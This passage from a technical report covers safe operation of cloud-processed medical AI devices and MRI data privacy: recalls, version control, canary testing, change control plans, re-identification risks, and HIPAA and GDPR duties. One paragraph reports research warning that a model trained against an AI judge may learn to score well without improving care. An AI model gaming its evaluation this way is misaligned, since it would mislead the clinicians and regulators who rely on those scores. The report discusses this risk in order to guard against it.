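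The FDA lists the cause as "use error". In device regulation, this normally means that a person's action or inaction while using the device led to a result the maker did not intend. Since there was only one copy of the software, that person probably worked for the monitoring service rather than for a clinic. It is unclear from the term who turned the step off, whether they meant to, or why nobody noticed for two years. Poor design could also have contributed, because such errors are more likely if a program lets one person disable a safety step without a warning. The FDA can revise the recorded cause until the recall ends.

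### A fixed version number in every result

Philips calls the fault a "software configuration issue", and the recall covers versions 6.5 to 7.4. The faulty setting evidently persisted across these versions, so checking the version number would not have exposed the problem. Each result should therefore include a record of everything that can alter it: the program, the neural network, the settings and, for a low-field scan, the field map.

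Each of these identifiers must always refer to the same version. In a system like Tyger, the configuration file names a container, and a name such as "latest" can later refer to a different program. A digest, which is a long number computed from the container's contents, is safer because it changes if even one byte of them changes. The server should write this digest, and another for the settings, into the header of every image. If the maker later finds a fault, it can then list the affected patients within minutes.

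In its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks makers of AI devices how users will see version information when they review a result. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for managing clinical AI across hospital units and suppliers, includes a central registry that logs changes and allows a return to an earlier version.

### Known cases sent through the live system

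Makers usually test new software on a separate computer, whose settings may differ from the live server's. So they should also send stored cases with known answers through the live system, from where patients' data enter to where a person reads the result. A heart-monitoring service could submit an old recording with a known heart block under an invented name and check that it appears on a technician's screen within the hour. For MRI, the morning test file can serve the same purpose if software compares the returned image with a stored reference, rather than only checking that an image came back.

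If a fault loses 5% of events at random, a single test event has a 95% chance of missing it, and the service needs about 60 test events for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the fault loses only events that need a second analysis step to find, thousands of cases that the first step can detect will pass, but one recording that needs the second step will reveal the fault. The test set therefore needs at least one case for every route through the software. Test cases also need clear labels so that nobody mistakes them for real patients' data.

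### How soon a count would reveal a 5% loss

A monitoring service can also count the events that reach its technicians and raise an alarm when the number falls. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √n if events arrive independently and average n per period. An alarm set three standard deviations below the average will go off by mistake in about one period in 740.

A fault that removes a share f of the events lowers the expected count by fn. This brings the expected count down to the alarm level when

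fn = 3√n, which gives n = (3/f)²

For a 5% loss, n is 3,600. The chance of an alarm is only about 50%, because the actual count is equally likely to fall above or below the alarm level. With 10,000 events, the alarm level is 9,700 and the expected count after the loss is 9,500, so the chance of an alarm rises to about 98%.

| Who counts | Events per day | Even chance of an alarm | 98% chance of an alarm |
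|---|---|---|---|
| Central service | 1,000 | 4 days | 10 days |
| Large hospital | 20 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Small clinic | 1 | 10 years | 27 years |

These volumes and the 5% are illustrative, because the recall entry does not give the share of events that Philips's software lost. The example shows why the central service has to do the counting.

Real events are less independent than the formula assumes, since one patient with atrial fibrillation can produce dozens. If this doubles the usual variation, the alarm needs four times as many events, which the central service would take 40 days to collect instead of ten. Counts also fall when fewer patients are wearing monitors, so the service should track events per monitored patient per day. The alarm's baseline must come from a period when the system was working properly, because if the service first turned the alarm on after the fault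 began, the reduced count would look normal.

A ledger can make lost events quicker to find. The software numbers every incoming event and records whether a technician reviewed it, a rule rejected it or it is still waiting. Each night, it lists the events with none of these statuses, so even one lost event shows up the next morning. The ledger would not reveal a fault that wrongly marked events as rejected, so the service should also count the events in each status.

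### Trying a new version at a few sites and going back

A new version can first run in the background. The server processes the same data with both versions, the clinic sees only the old version's result, and the maker studies the differences. This takes extra computing time but puts no patient at risk.

The maker can then switch a few sites with different scanners and patients to the new version. If 300 scans there show no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%, by the same 3/n rule as for reader studies. Three clinics that each do ten scans a day would reach 300 scans in ten working days. The maker should treat a change to the settings as cautiously as a new program, and a second person should approve any change that turns off an analysis step.

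If the new version fails, the maker rolls back to the old one. This is quick only if the old container is still in storage, still runs on the current server and can read the current data files. The maker should practise the rollback and decide in advance what triggers it, such as one failed test case. Without an agreed trigger, staff may spend a day arguing about whether the fault is real while the new version keeps producing results.

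Rollback corrects only future results. To correct earlier ones, the maker needs the raw data, as Philips did. A clinic that does ten low-field brain scans a day collects about 5,000 in two years, or 160 GB. At 84 seconds per scan, one cloud GPU could reprocess them all in five days. A doctor would then have to review every image whose changes might matter, and someone should telephone the clinic about urgent findings rather than leave them in a summary.

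### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A regulator authorises a particular version of a device, and a significant change normally needs a new application. Most AI devices in the US get 510(k) clearance, which permits the sale of a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median 510(k) review of such devices took 151 days in 2024.

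A predetermined change control plan avoids repeating that wait. The maker describes future changes in an application, the regulator authorises the plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan then need no new application. US law has provided for such plans since December 2022. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, and specifies whether software or a person will apply it and whether it will reach every site or only some.
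- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The changes must stay within the device's intended use. They can include retraining a model to make it more accurate, accepting data from another make of scanner, or moving to updated cloud infrastructure. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided that the model still detects almost as many true cases. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to offer that use, because the plan did not include it.

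A manufacturer must not release a version that fails its tests. A change that departs from the manufacturer's plan will probably need a new application, and releasing it without one can lead to legal action, including seizure of the device.

Repeated updates can also erode performance even if each one passes its test. Suppose a model finds 90% of lesions, and each update is allowed to lower that figure by up to two percentage points. After five updates, the figure could be 80%. If each version must also stay within two points of the original, the figure cannot fall below 88%. The FDA's guidance therefore recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the most recent one.

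*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original when tested on data from patients whose records were not used in retraining. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

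A plan covers only the changes a maker intends to make. It would not by itself show that someone had turned off an analysis step, so a device with an authorised plan still needs live test cases and event counts.

The FDA's current recommendations for AI devices are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which replaced the 2024 version in August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. A separate FDA draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, proposes a similar policy for devices in general.

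Canada and the UK have joined the FDA in publishing five guiding principles for these plans, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Frameworks and principles*. In August 2026, the IMDRF, an international group of regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which has the same three-part structure and covers all medical device software, with or without AI. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the maker specified them at the first assessment.

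IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept such plans, and that others differ on which changes need approval. If one country has authorised an update and another has not, a maker that serves both from a single server must either run two versions and send each clinic's data to the right one, or hold the update back everywhere.

Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a change control plan. Radiology devices made up 125 of the 168, but only 15 of the 28 with a plan. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, so the count mostly reflects earlier decisions, and the share may have grown since. The table in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* has no column for change control plans, so a buyer has to ask the maker or look in the device's public summary, which should mention any plan.

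### Freezing a model or updating it often

Supporters of frequent updates argue that approving a fixed system once does not suit AI. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on guiding principles for AI, describes models as evolving as they are exposed to new data and warns of the risks of outdated validation. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, adds that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay improvements that would help patients.

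Models change by themselves less than the first argument implies. Most current AI devices use fixed algorithms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance. But a fixed model can become less accurate when its inputs change, and keeping it fixed leaves the resulting errors uncorrected. A scanner's maker might alter how its software prepares raw data. In the fastMRI challenge, a difference of this kind between manufacturers greatly reduced image quality. A clinic might also start to see patients unlike those in the training data.

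The case for freezing the software on the server is that a reader study applies to the version the readers saw, and each update makes it less certain that the results still hold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also finds that US review before sale is stronger than monitoring afterwards. Frequent updates therefore shift more of the risk to the period after sale, when oversight is weaker.

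AI now makes updates faster to produce, because one model can judge which version of another is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that a model trained to satisfy such a judge may learn to score well without giving better care, and that judges from different model families can share the same errors. It proposes independent clinical evaluation of any update that an AI judge has selected under a change control plan. It also acknowledges that the evidence is new and that several of its claims rest mainly on preprints. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor but does not settle what evidence an AI-selected update needs.

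A manufacturer cannot freeze a server completely, because its operating system and network software need security patches. The manufacturer can install those patches quickly, then rerun the known cases, without changing the model. How often it should update the model depends on how long a proper test takes. The test with 200 planted lesions takes less than five hours, so a manufacturer could repeat it every week. A reader study can take months, so a manufacturer should not make monthly changes that require one.

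Clinics also need some control over when updates take effect. The contract should require notice of each update, a description of the changes and the option to stay on the old version for a fixed period. A clinic halfway through a course of follow-up scans could then finish on the version it started with, so that a difference between two images is more likely to come from the patient than from the software.

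## Keeping raw patient data secure and hard to identify

Storing old raw data lets a manufacturer correct past results, as Philips did for its heart monitors, but the data is also valuable to thieves. Free software can turn a raw MRI (k-space) file, which looks like noise when opened, into a picture of the patient's head.

An MRD file also has a header with optional fields for the patient's name, hospital number, date of birth, sex, height and weight, and for the referring doctor. Other fields record the date and time of the scan, the hospital and the scanner's serial number. Each readout can carry its own time stamps, including the time since the last heartbeat if the scanner was following the pulse.

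Details that look harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. If a clinic scans ten people a day, a record showing the clinic's name and the date must belong to one of those ten. If the record also shows the exact time, a neighbour who saw the patient arrive can tell whose it is.

*De-Identification of Medical Imaging Data* (2024) describes a tool that clears these fields from Siemens raw files. The tool can also remove the face or skull from finished images, but it does not change the k-space samples, so the raw file still contains the patient's anatomy.

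### Matching head scans to photographs

A head scan records the skin as well as the brain, so software can rebuild the face. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, describe a 2019 experiment in which researchers rebuilt the faces of 84 volunteers from MRI scans, made ten photograph-like pictures of each and trained Microsoft's face recognition service on them. They then gave the service five real photographs of each volunteer. It ranked the correct scan first for 70 of the 84 and among its top five for 80.

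Later versions of Microsoft's service did better. In *Comparing de‐facing software MiDeFace and mri_reface according to privacy protection* (2025), Schwarz, Prakaashana and colleagues matched 203 of 207 people. Microsoft now restricts access to the service, so in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025), Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues tried free software on 182 people. It still matched 58% to 59% of them.

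Researchers who publish head scans usually remove or replace the face first, which lowers the match rate considerably:

| Face in the scan | People | Software | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (2019) | 84 | Microsoft | 83% |
| Intact (2021) | 157 | Microsoft | 97% |
| Intact (2025) | 207 | Microsoft | 98% |
| Intact (2025) | 182 | Free programs | 58–59% |
| Removed or blurred (2021) | 157 | Microsoft | 3–10% |
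| Removed, then filled in with an average face (2021) | 157 | Microsoft | 28–38% |
| Replaced by the program mri_reface (2025) | 207 | Microsoft | 8% |
| Altered by the program MiDeFace (2025) | 207 | Microsoft | 12% |

The sixth row shows what a skilled attacker could do. Filling the gap with an average face gave the recognition software a complete head, and whatever remained of the real face then helped it find the person. In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the missing part using diffusion models, a type of AI that generates realistic images. They trained the models on 180 people and tested them on 484 others. The rebuilt faces were closer to the real ones than an average face was, but the researchers compared distances between surfaces and did not report a match rate for this test.

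Match rates also depend on the type of scan. *MRI_reface*, a university guide to the program, lists rates of 96% to 98% for detailed 3D scans, 44% to 45% for two other types, including one made of separate slices, and 8% or less for scans of blood flow and brain activity. A low-field scan with coarse slices would probably be harder to match than a detailed hospital scan. But the server sharpens the scan, which may also make the face clearer.

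All of these rates come from small groups in which every person had both a scan and a photograph. A thief with one unidentified scan might have to search a whole city. Jwa and colleagues simulated this with artificial people, each described by 1,000 random numbers. They added enough noise to reproduce the match rate of about 10% for defaced scans of 157 people. The rate fell to 0.8% among 6,500 people and to 0.03% among 865,000, roughly the number of people aged 20 to 49 around Pittsburgh. When they started from the 38% rate for filled-in faces, it fell to 8.6% among 6,500 people and 0.6% among 865,000.

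These low rates should not reassure a clinic that sends out raw data, because its scans still include faces. The match rate would start at 97% instead of 10% and would probably fall more slowly. The thief may also be looking for one particular person. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, finding a known person in a small set of scans is notably easier than putting a name to an unknown scan. For example, someone with a photograph of a politician and one day's files from the right clinic would have only ten faces to compare with it.

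### Recognising a brain or a heartbeat

A brain scan with the face removed still shows the shape of the brain, which differs from person to person and changes little over several years. An attacker who has another scan of the same patient, perhaps from a different hospital, can compare the two to try to identify the patient. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that re-identified 66% to 73% of people this way from scans whose faces had been removed using four different programs.

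They also tested whether a clinic could hide a patient's identity by sending a neural network's summary of the scan, a list of several hundred to about two thousand numbers, instead of the image. Using summaries from the most revealing networks, they could still match as many as 99% of scans to another scan of the same person in a group of 69 people, and more than 90% in a group of 150. Nobody had trained these networks to recognise people. A clinic that runs the first layers of a network on site and sends only the output therefore can't assume the output is anonymous.

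Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, asked experts to list types of brain data and rate how easily each could identify someone. Unprocessed structural images had a median rating of 5 out of 5, with almost no disagreement. The final list of 34 types also included maps and summary tables, and the experts judged that between 38% and 67% of the types on it could be shared with few restrictions.

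Heart recordings can identify people too. The review *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reports accuracies of 75% to 100% for recognising people by their ECG, depending on the device and recording length. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Rahmani (2025) assumed an attacker with only partial knowledge and re-identified people with 85% accuracy among 109 participants. The method wrongly recognised 15.6% of people who were not in the database and missed 12.8% of those who were.

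That first error rate matters in a large search. If only one in 100 of the people an attacker checks is in the stolen database, false matches outnumber true ones by about 18 to one. If the attacker already knows that a person wore the monitor, false matches of this kind can't occur, and the ECG becomes much stronger evidence.

### Why a face is hard to remove from k-space

In a finished image, the face occupies its own set of points, and a program can blank them. In k-space, every sample contains a contribution from the whole head, so no group of samples holds only the face. To remove it, the clinic would have to subtract what the scanner recorded from the face alone:

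y′ = y − Af

Here f is an image of only the face, and A is the encoding. The clinic can get f only by reconstructing the head, which is the work it wanted the server to do.

If the scanner took every sample on a regular grid, the control computer can easily remove the face from the raw data by applying an inverse Fourier transform, blanking the face and transforming the image back. This is much harder when the scanner skips samples. In the four-point example from the section on testing images, a scan at double speed gave only the sum of the first and third points, which was 8. If the first point is the nose and the third is brain tissue, the clinic can't subtract the nose without working out how much of the 8 belongs to it. An uneven magnetic field causes a similar problem by moving signal from the face onto signal from the brain. For radial scans, MaRGE has no local image in which to find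 the face.

Mattern, Knoll and colleagues (2020), in *Chemical shift–based prospective k-space anonymization*, hid the face during the scan instead. A volunteer wore a mask that was filled with rapeseed oil and cost less than €15 to make. Hydrogen in oil gives a signal at a slightly different frequency from hydrogen in water, so the oil appears shifted in the image, and the team chose scan settings that moved it onto the face. A shift of 3.3 to 4.9 mm worked best; at 1 mm, software could remove much of the mask from the image. The team tested the method on one person at 7 tesla, and the mask left the eyes, nose and mouth uncovered.

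The mask would not work on the Mbarara scanner, because the difference in frequency shrinks as the magnetic field weakens. At the scanner's 46 mT, the difference is about 7 Hz. Each pixel spans 166 Hz, so the oil would shift in the image by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

*MR RawDeface* (Liu and Chiew, May 2026) presents an open-source tool that removes faces from raw data recorded with several coils. Liu and Chiew have not yet published any match rates. Even a perfect tool would be unsuitable for some patients, because a doctor may need to see the eyes, sinuses or jaw. A clinic that uses remote processing should therefore assume that the head data the server receives can identify the patient.

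### Fewer fields, codes and encryption

The simplest way to protect patient data is to send less of it. MaRGE already converts each file to MRD on the control computer, and the conversion program can copy only the header fields on a short approved list. The server needs the sampling pattern, image size, scanner model and noise recording, but not the patient's name, date of birth or hospital. The clinic's software can check the serial number and date of the field map before uploading, so those don't need to be sent either. A thief who copies the file then finds no written identifiers in it, although the server's connection records still show which clinic sent the file and when.

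The result has to get back to the right patient, so the clinic replaces the name with a code and keeps a list that links the two. The file is then pseudonymised, meaning that someone with the list can still connect it to a person. The code must be random. If software computes it from a six-digit hospital number by a known formula, an attacker can try all million possibilities in about a second. The clinic also needs a backup of the list, because if the list is lost, nobody can tell whose images have come back. The code hides the patient's name from the server's staff, but it does not prevent them from rebuilding the patient's face from the images.

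Encryption in transit scrambles the data between the clinic and the server, so people on the clinic's Wi-Fi or at the internet companies along the route can't read it. Encryption at rest scrambles the stored copy, which protects it if someone takes the disk.

Encryption does not stop an intruder who logs in as a legitimate user, because the system decrypts the files as usual. In 2025, Oracle told hospitals that someone had gained access to patient data on old servers from Cerner, the medical records company it had bought. The intruder had used a customer's login details. The servers held patient records rather than raw scans, but encryption would not have protected scans either. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, such as a physical security key, makes a stolen password much less useful. Each clinic's account should also be able to open only that clinic's files.

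### Hiding data from the server while it computes

Ordinary encryption doesn't preserve the arithmetic relationships between numbers, so the server has to decrypt the file before it can reconstruct the image. During reconstruction, the patient's data are readable in the server's memory, where an administrator or malicious software could copy them.

Protected hardware, also known as confidential computing, closes much of this gap. The processor encrypts the memory that a program uses, with a key that stays inside the chip. Before the clinic sends any data, the chip sends it a signed statement with the digest of the program it has loaded. The clinic's software releases the key that decrypts the scan only if that digest belongs to an approved version. This keeps the cloud company's administrators and its other customers from accessing the data, and usually slows long computations only slightly.

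This protection cannot stop the approved program itself from leaking data, and someone with physical access to the machine may still be able to attack the hardware. The GPU needs the protection as well as the main processor. NVIDIA first offered it in full on the H100, the generation after the A100 that ran the Valencia reconstructions.

A server can also process patient data without receiving the raw values. In the two-point example from the first section, the scanner measured 8 and 2, and the true image was 5 and 3. Suppose the clinic adds two secret numbers, 100 and 40, and sends 108 and 42. The server takes half the sum and half the difference, and returns 75 and 33. The secret numbers alone would give 70 and 30, so the clinic subtracts these and gets 5 and 3.

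This works because the calculation uses only addition, subtraction and halving. A neural network also has steps such as replacing every negative number with zero, which the server can't do directly because it can't determine whether the hidden number is negative. Homomorphic encryption can approximate such steps with long series of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers, but this takes a lot of computation.

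Slowdowns of a thousandfold or more are common. At a thousandfold, the server would need nearly six hours for the Valencia team's distortion correction and 57 hours for the radial knee scan. These times are roughly three to four times as long as the scanner's own control computer needed, without sending the data anywhere. For low-field MRI, a clinic that distrusts the server this much would do better with its own GPU.

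### Deletion, access logs and local processing

If the server deletes each scan once the clinic confirms that the image arrived, a thief can take less. Suppose 500 clinics each send ten scans each working day. A server that deletes everything within a day holds about 5,000 scans, while one that keeps everything for two years holds 2.5 million. Deletion has to cover backups, temporary files, copies that engineers make while investigating a fault, and data on servers awaiting replacement, like the old ones at Oracle.

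The clinic can keep the raw data itself, and send the affected files back if the maker later has to correct a faulty result.

Access logs record who opened each file and when. They can help cut a theft short and show whose data the thief took, but they don't prevent it. If a service processes each scan only once, staff should investigate any scan that is opened a second time. An account that normally opens ten files a day should trigger an alarm when it opens a hundred. The service should immediately copy each log entry to a separate system, because an intruder may try to erase the original.

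When patient data is processed locally, it can't leak from a cloud company or on its way there over the internet, but it can still leak from the clinic's own computers, which may be less well protected than a data centre. Attackers who encrypt a hospital's servers often copy the files first. A GPU computer in a small clinic needs an encrypted disk and a locked room, and it should not be connected directly to the internet.

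### Where the Contec monitor sent its data

These protections assume that a device sends data only where its owner expects. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FDA warned that the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor made by a Chinese company, might send data elsewhere. The monitor records ECG, blood pressure and other vital signs.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes an internet address built into the patient monitor's software. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. CISA's team connected a monitor to a simulated network, entered an invented patient and attached sensors. When the monitor started up, it connected to a stand-in for the address and began sending it the patient's details and readings. The software could also fetch files from the address and overwrite its own programs without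 checking the files. The team saw the monitor try to reach the university but did not observe any exchange with it.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) told patients who relied on remote monitoring to unplug their monitor and find another, and told everyone else to disconnect theirs from the network. The FDA knew of no attacks or injuries.

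The security company Claroty took a monitor apart and disagreed about the motive, concluding that the monitor most likely had an insecure design and not a hidden backdoor. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* shows that Contec prints the address in its manuals and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer. In a hospital that sets up its network this way, the data can stay in the building. But Contec picked a public address instead of one reserved for private networks, so if the hospital has no computer with that address and the monitor can reach the internet, the monitor sends the data to the university. Davila Loranca, in *Healthcare Monitors at Risk Beyond a Backdoor*, an analysis for the security company Palo Alto Networks, agreed with Claroty, partly because the software openly prints an error message when the connection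 fails.

CISA's February revision of its advisory, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, explains that the file-fetching function starts when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. The advisory now also covers a similar function that Claroty had reported. CISA still classes both as hidden functionality, and confirms that the default settings send unencrypted patient data to the public address. Claroty also warns that the monitor can leak data, so the remaining dispute is about Contec's intentions. In July, the FDA announced a patch from Contec that removes all networking from the monitor.

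A buyer can repeat CISA's test on any device before connecting it to a real network. Staff enter data for an invented patient, run the device for a day, including a restart and an update, and record every address it tries to reach. The clinic's firewall should then block everything except the addresses the maker has listed and explained. This would have stopped the Contec leak whatever its cause, though it would not prevent an approved server from passing the data on to someone else.

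### Keeping scans to train models

The maker of a remote service has a strong reason to keep patient data. The Valencia team had to clean its low-field images with SNRAware, a network trained only on high-field scans. A company that receives low-field scans every day could use them to improve such a network. Storage is no obstacle, because a year of scans from 500 clinics would take up about 40 TB, which fits on a few large disks.

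Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *Cloud-Magnetic Resonance Imaging Systems*, propose keeping uploaded scans for 40 years, then 50, and eventually forever. Methods of identifying people will improve over that time, so a scan that is hard to identify today may become easy to identify long before it is due to be deleted. Jwa and colleagues cite a test in which 2009 software matched 27.5% of faces rebuilt from CT scans to photographs. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* reports more recent rates for CT of 78% to 83%.

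Removing faces from medical images before storage makes patients harder to identify, but it can interfere with later uses of the images. *Balancing privacy and performance* tested several methods on 600 imaging studies and found that the effect on AI tasks depends on the method. In *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, replacing the face with mri_reface noticeably changed the calculated radiation doses for patients with head and neck scans.

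A reconstruction network also has to learn from k-space data, and the maker can't simply cut the face out of those. It could remove the face from the finished image and calculate artificial k-space data from the rest, but these would lack the interference and hardware faults that are most important for a low-field network to learn. Researchers have often avoided the problem by using scans that leave out the face. Mattern and colleagues note that most public raw data came from knees, or from slices of the brain above the eyes.

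Zhou and colleagues also suggest federated learning, in which each hospital trains the network on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the network. The scans stay at the hospital, although an attacker can sometimes recover details of them from those changes. Each clinic would also need a GPU capable of training, and a clinic with such a GPU could reconstruct its own images on site.

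Deleting a scan after training doesn't remove its influence on the network. Networks sometimes memorise individual training examples, and reliably removing one patient's influence usually means retraining without that patient's data. The maker therefore has to decide before training which scans it may use. It should copy those scans into a separate store with its own codes, access limited to a few people and a fixed deletion date, while the server that handles daily work continues to delete everything else.

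## Sending health data to a server lawfully

A clinic needs the legal right to send a scan to a server, even if the scan is encrypted and later deleted. Before sending the first file, the clinic has to know whose data it contains, who decides how to use the data, who handles them, on what legal ground, in which country and for how long. Any use beyond the patient's own care needs separate permission. Most of the rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) in the US and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the European Union.

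### Is a coded scan still personal data?

The GDPR covers information about anyone who can be identified. If a clinic replaces the patient's name on a scan with a random code but keeps a list matching codes to names, it can still identify the patient, so the scan remains personal data for the clinic. The server company doesn't have the list, so it may claim that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that coded data can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a code that only the Board could link to a name. Because the Board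 could identify the people who commented, it had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

A company that reconstructs coded knee scans could rely on this ruling. The argument is much weaker for head scans, because the company's own software produces an image from which someone could rebuild the patient's face. In both cases, the clinic must tell patients who receives their scans. It should also sign a full data protection contract with the company, because the company may be able to identify patients if it later obtains other data about them.

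In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that the organisation would then have no GDPR obligations for that information. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council would keep the existing definition. Parliament had not yet agreed on a position, so negotiations with the Council could not begin, and the existing definition still applies.

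The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), addresses identifiability in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself. Under the recital, if a company passes coded data to someone who can identify the patients, the data is personal for both. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that companies need this test in the binding text. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the removal of the Commission's definition. The choice between the two versions matters less for head scans than for most coded data, because a company that can rebuild a face from a scan would struggle to show under either version that the data is not personal.

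A clinic can take data outside HIPAA's rules in two ways. An expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, or the clinic can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates, device serial numbers, and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". The list doesn't include k-space data, the raw measurements from an MRI scan, but a clinic would be unwise to treat them as anonymous if software can reconstruct a face from them.

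### Contracts with the server company

Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A clinic that orders a scan for its patient is the controller. The server company is a processor as long as it follows the clinic's instructions, but becomes a controller for any use it chooses itself, such as training its own neural network.

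HIPAA applies to "covered entities", meaning health insurers, claims clearing houses, and providers that send standard transactions such as insurance claims electronically. A company that handles patient data for one of them is a "business associate". A clinic needs a business associate agreement with the device maker, and the maker needs one with the cloud company it rents servers from.

The two laws require similar contracts:

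| | HIPAA business associate agreement | GDPR Article 28 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the data | Only what the agreement or the law allows | Only on the clinic's documented instructions |
| Subcontractors | Must accept the same restrictions | Need the clinic's authorisation and the same duties |
| Data breach | Company tells the clinic within 60 days | Company tells the clinic without undue delay |
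| End of contract | Return or destroy the data if feasible | Delete or return the data, as the clinic chooses |
| Inspection | Company opens its records to the government | Company allows audits by the clinic |

Sixty days is a long time for a clinic not to know about a data theft, and the clinic can negotiate a shorter deadline with the company. In Europe, the clinic normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, so it should agree with the company on a deadline in hours. The European Commission wants a single EU website for reporting incidents, while the Council of the EU prefers one in each country.

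Under 2016 guidance on cloud computing from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a cloud company that stores encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it can't decrypt the data. Protected hardware that hides scans from the company's staff therefore doesn't remove the need for an agreement. The only exception is for companies that merely carry data, such as internet providers. HHS also says a business associate may not block a clinic's access to its patient data over a payment dispute. This protects the clinic's access to stored scans but doesn't oblige the company to keep reconstructing new ones.

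Both laws also require security measures. Article 32 of the GDPR requires protection that matches the risk, which can include encryption, the ability to restore data after a failure, and regular tests. HIPAA's Security Rule currently lets a clinic use an alternative to some measures, including encryption, if it documents why the alternative is reasonable. In January 2025, HHS proposed ending most of this flexibility. The proposal would require encryption and a second proof of identity at login, with few exceptions. It would also require plans to restore critical systems within 72 hours. A business associate that activated its emergency plan would have to tell its customers within 24 hours.

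The proposal to overhaul the HIPAA Security Rule drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In July 2026, HHS moved it to its list of long-term actions. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) gives the previous target as May 2026. The July 2027 date is a projection, not a deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026). Healthcare organisations continue to work under the existing rule until a final one takes effect, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026).

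A clinic can put the proposed measures into its contract without waiting for HHS. The 24-hour notice would be especially useful for remote processing, because the clinic would learn early that it needs its fallback. A 72-hour recovery target is harder to enforce, because the vendor may be unable to restore its servers in time even if the contract requires it. The radiotherapy department that depended on Elekta's cloud was still without its system after five days.

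### Treating a patient without asking for data consent

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. One exception covers diagnosis and treatment under a duty of professional secrecy. A clinic also needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as a public hospital's legal task or a contract with the patient. HIPAA allows a provider to share data for treatment without the patient's written authorisation.

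Consent is usually a poor legal basis for processing patient data remotely as part of care. It must be freely given, and a patient who would otherwise go without a diagnosis has little choice. The patient could also withdraw it partway through the processing. Patients still have to agree to the scan itself, and the clinic must explain where the data go.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and it lists large-scale use of health data as an example. A hospital that sends thousands of scans a year to an outside server will probably need one. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. For an MRI service, it should trace a scan through every computer that holds a copy, including backups and the engineers' test machines. It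 should also explain why the hospital doesn't use a GPU in its own building. If high risks remain despite the planned measures, the hospital must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

### Sending data abroad

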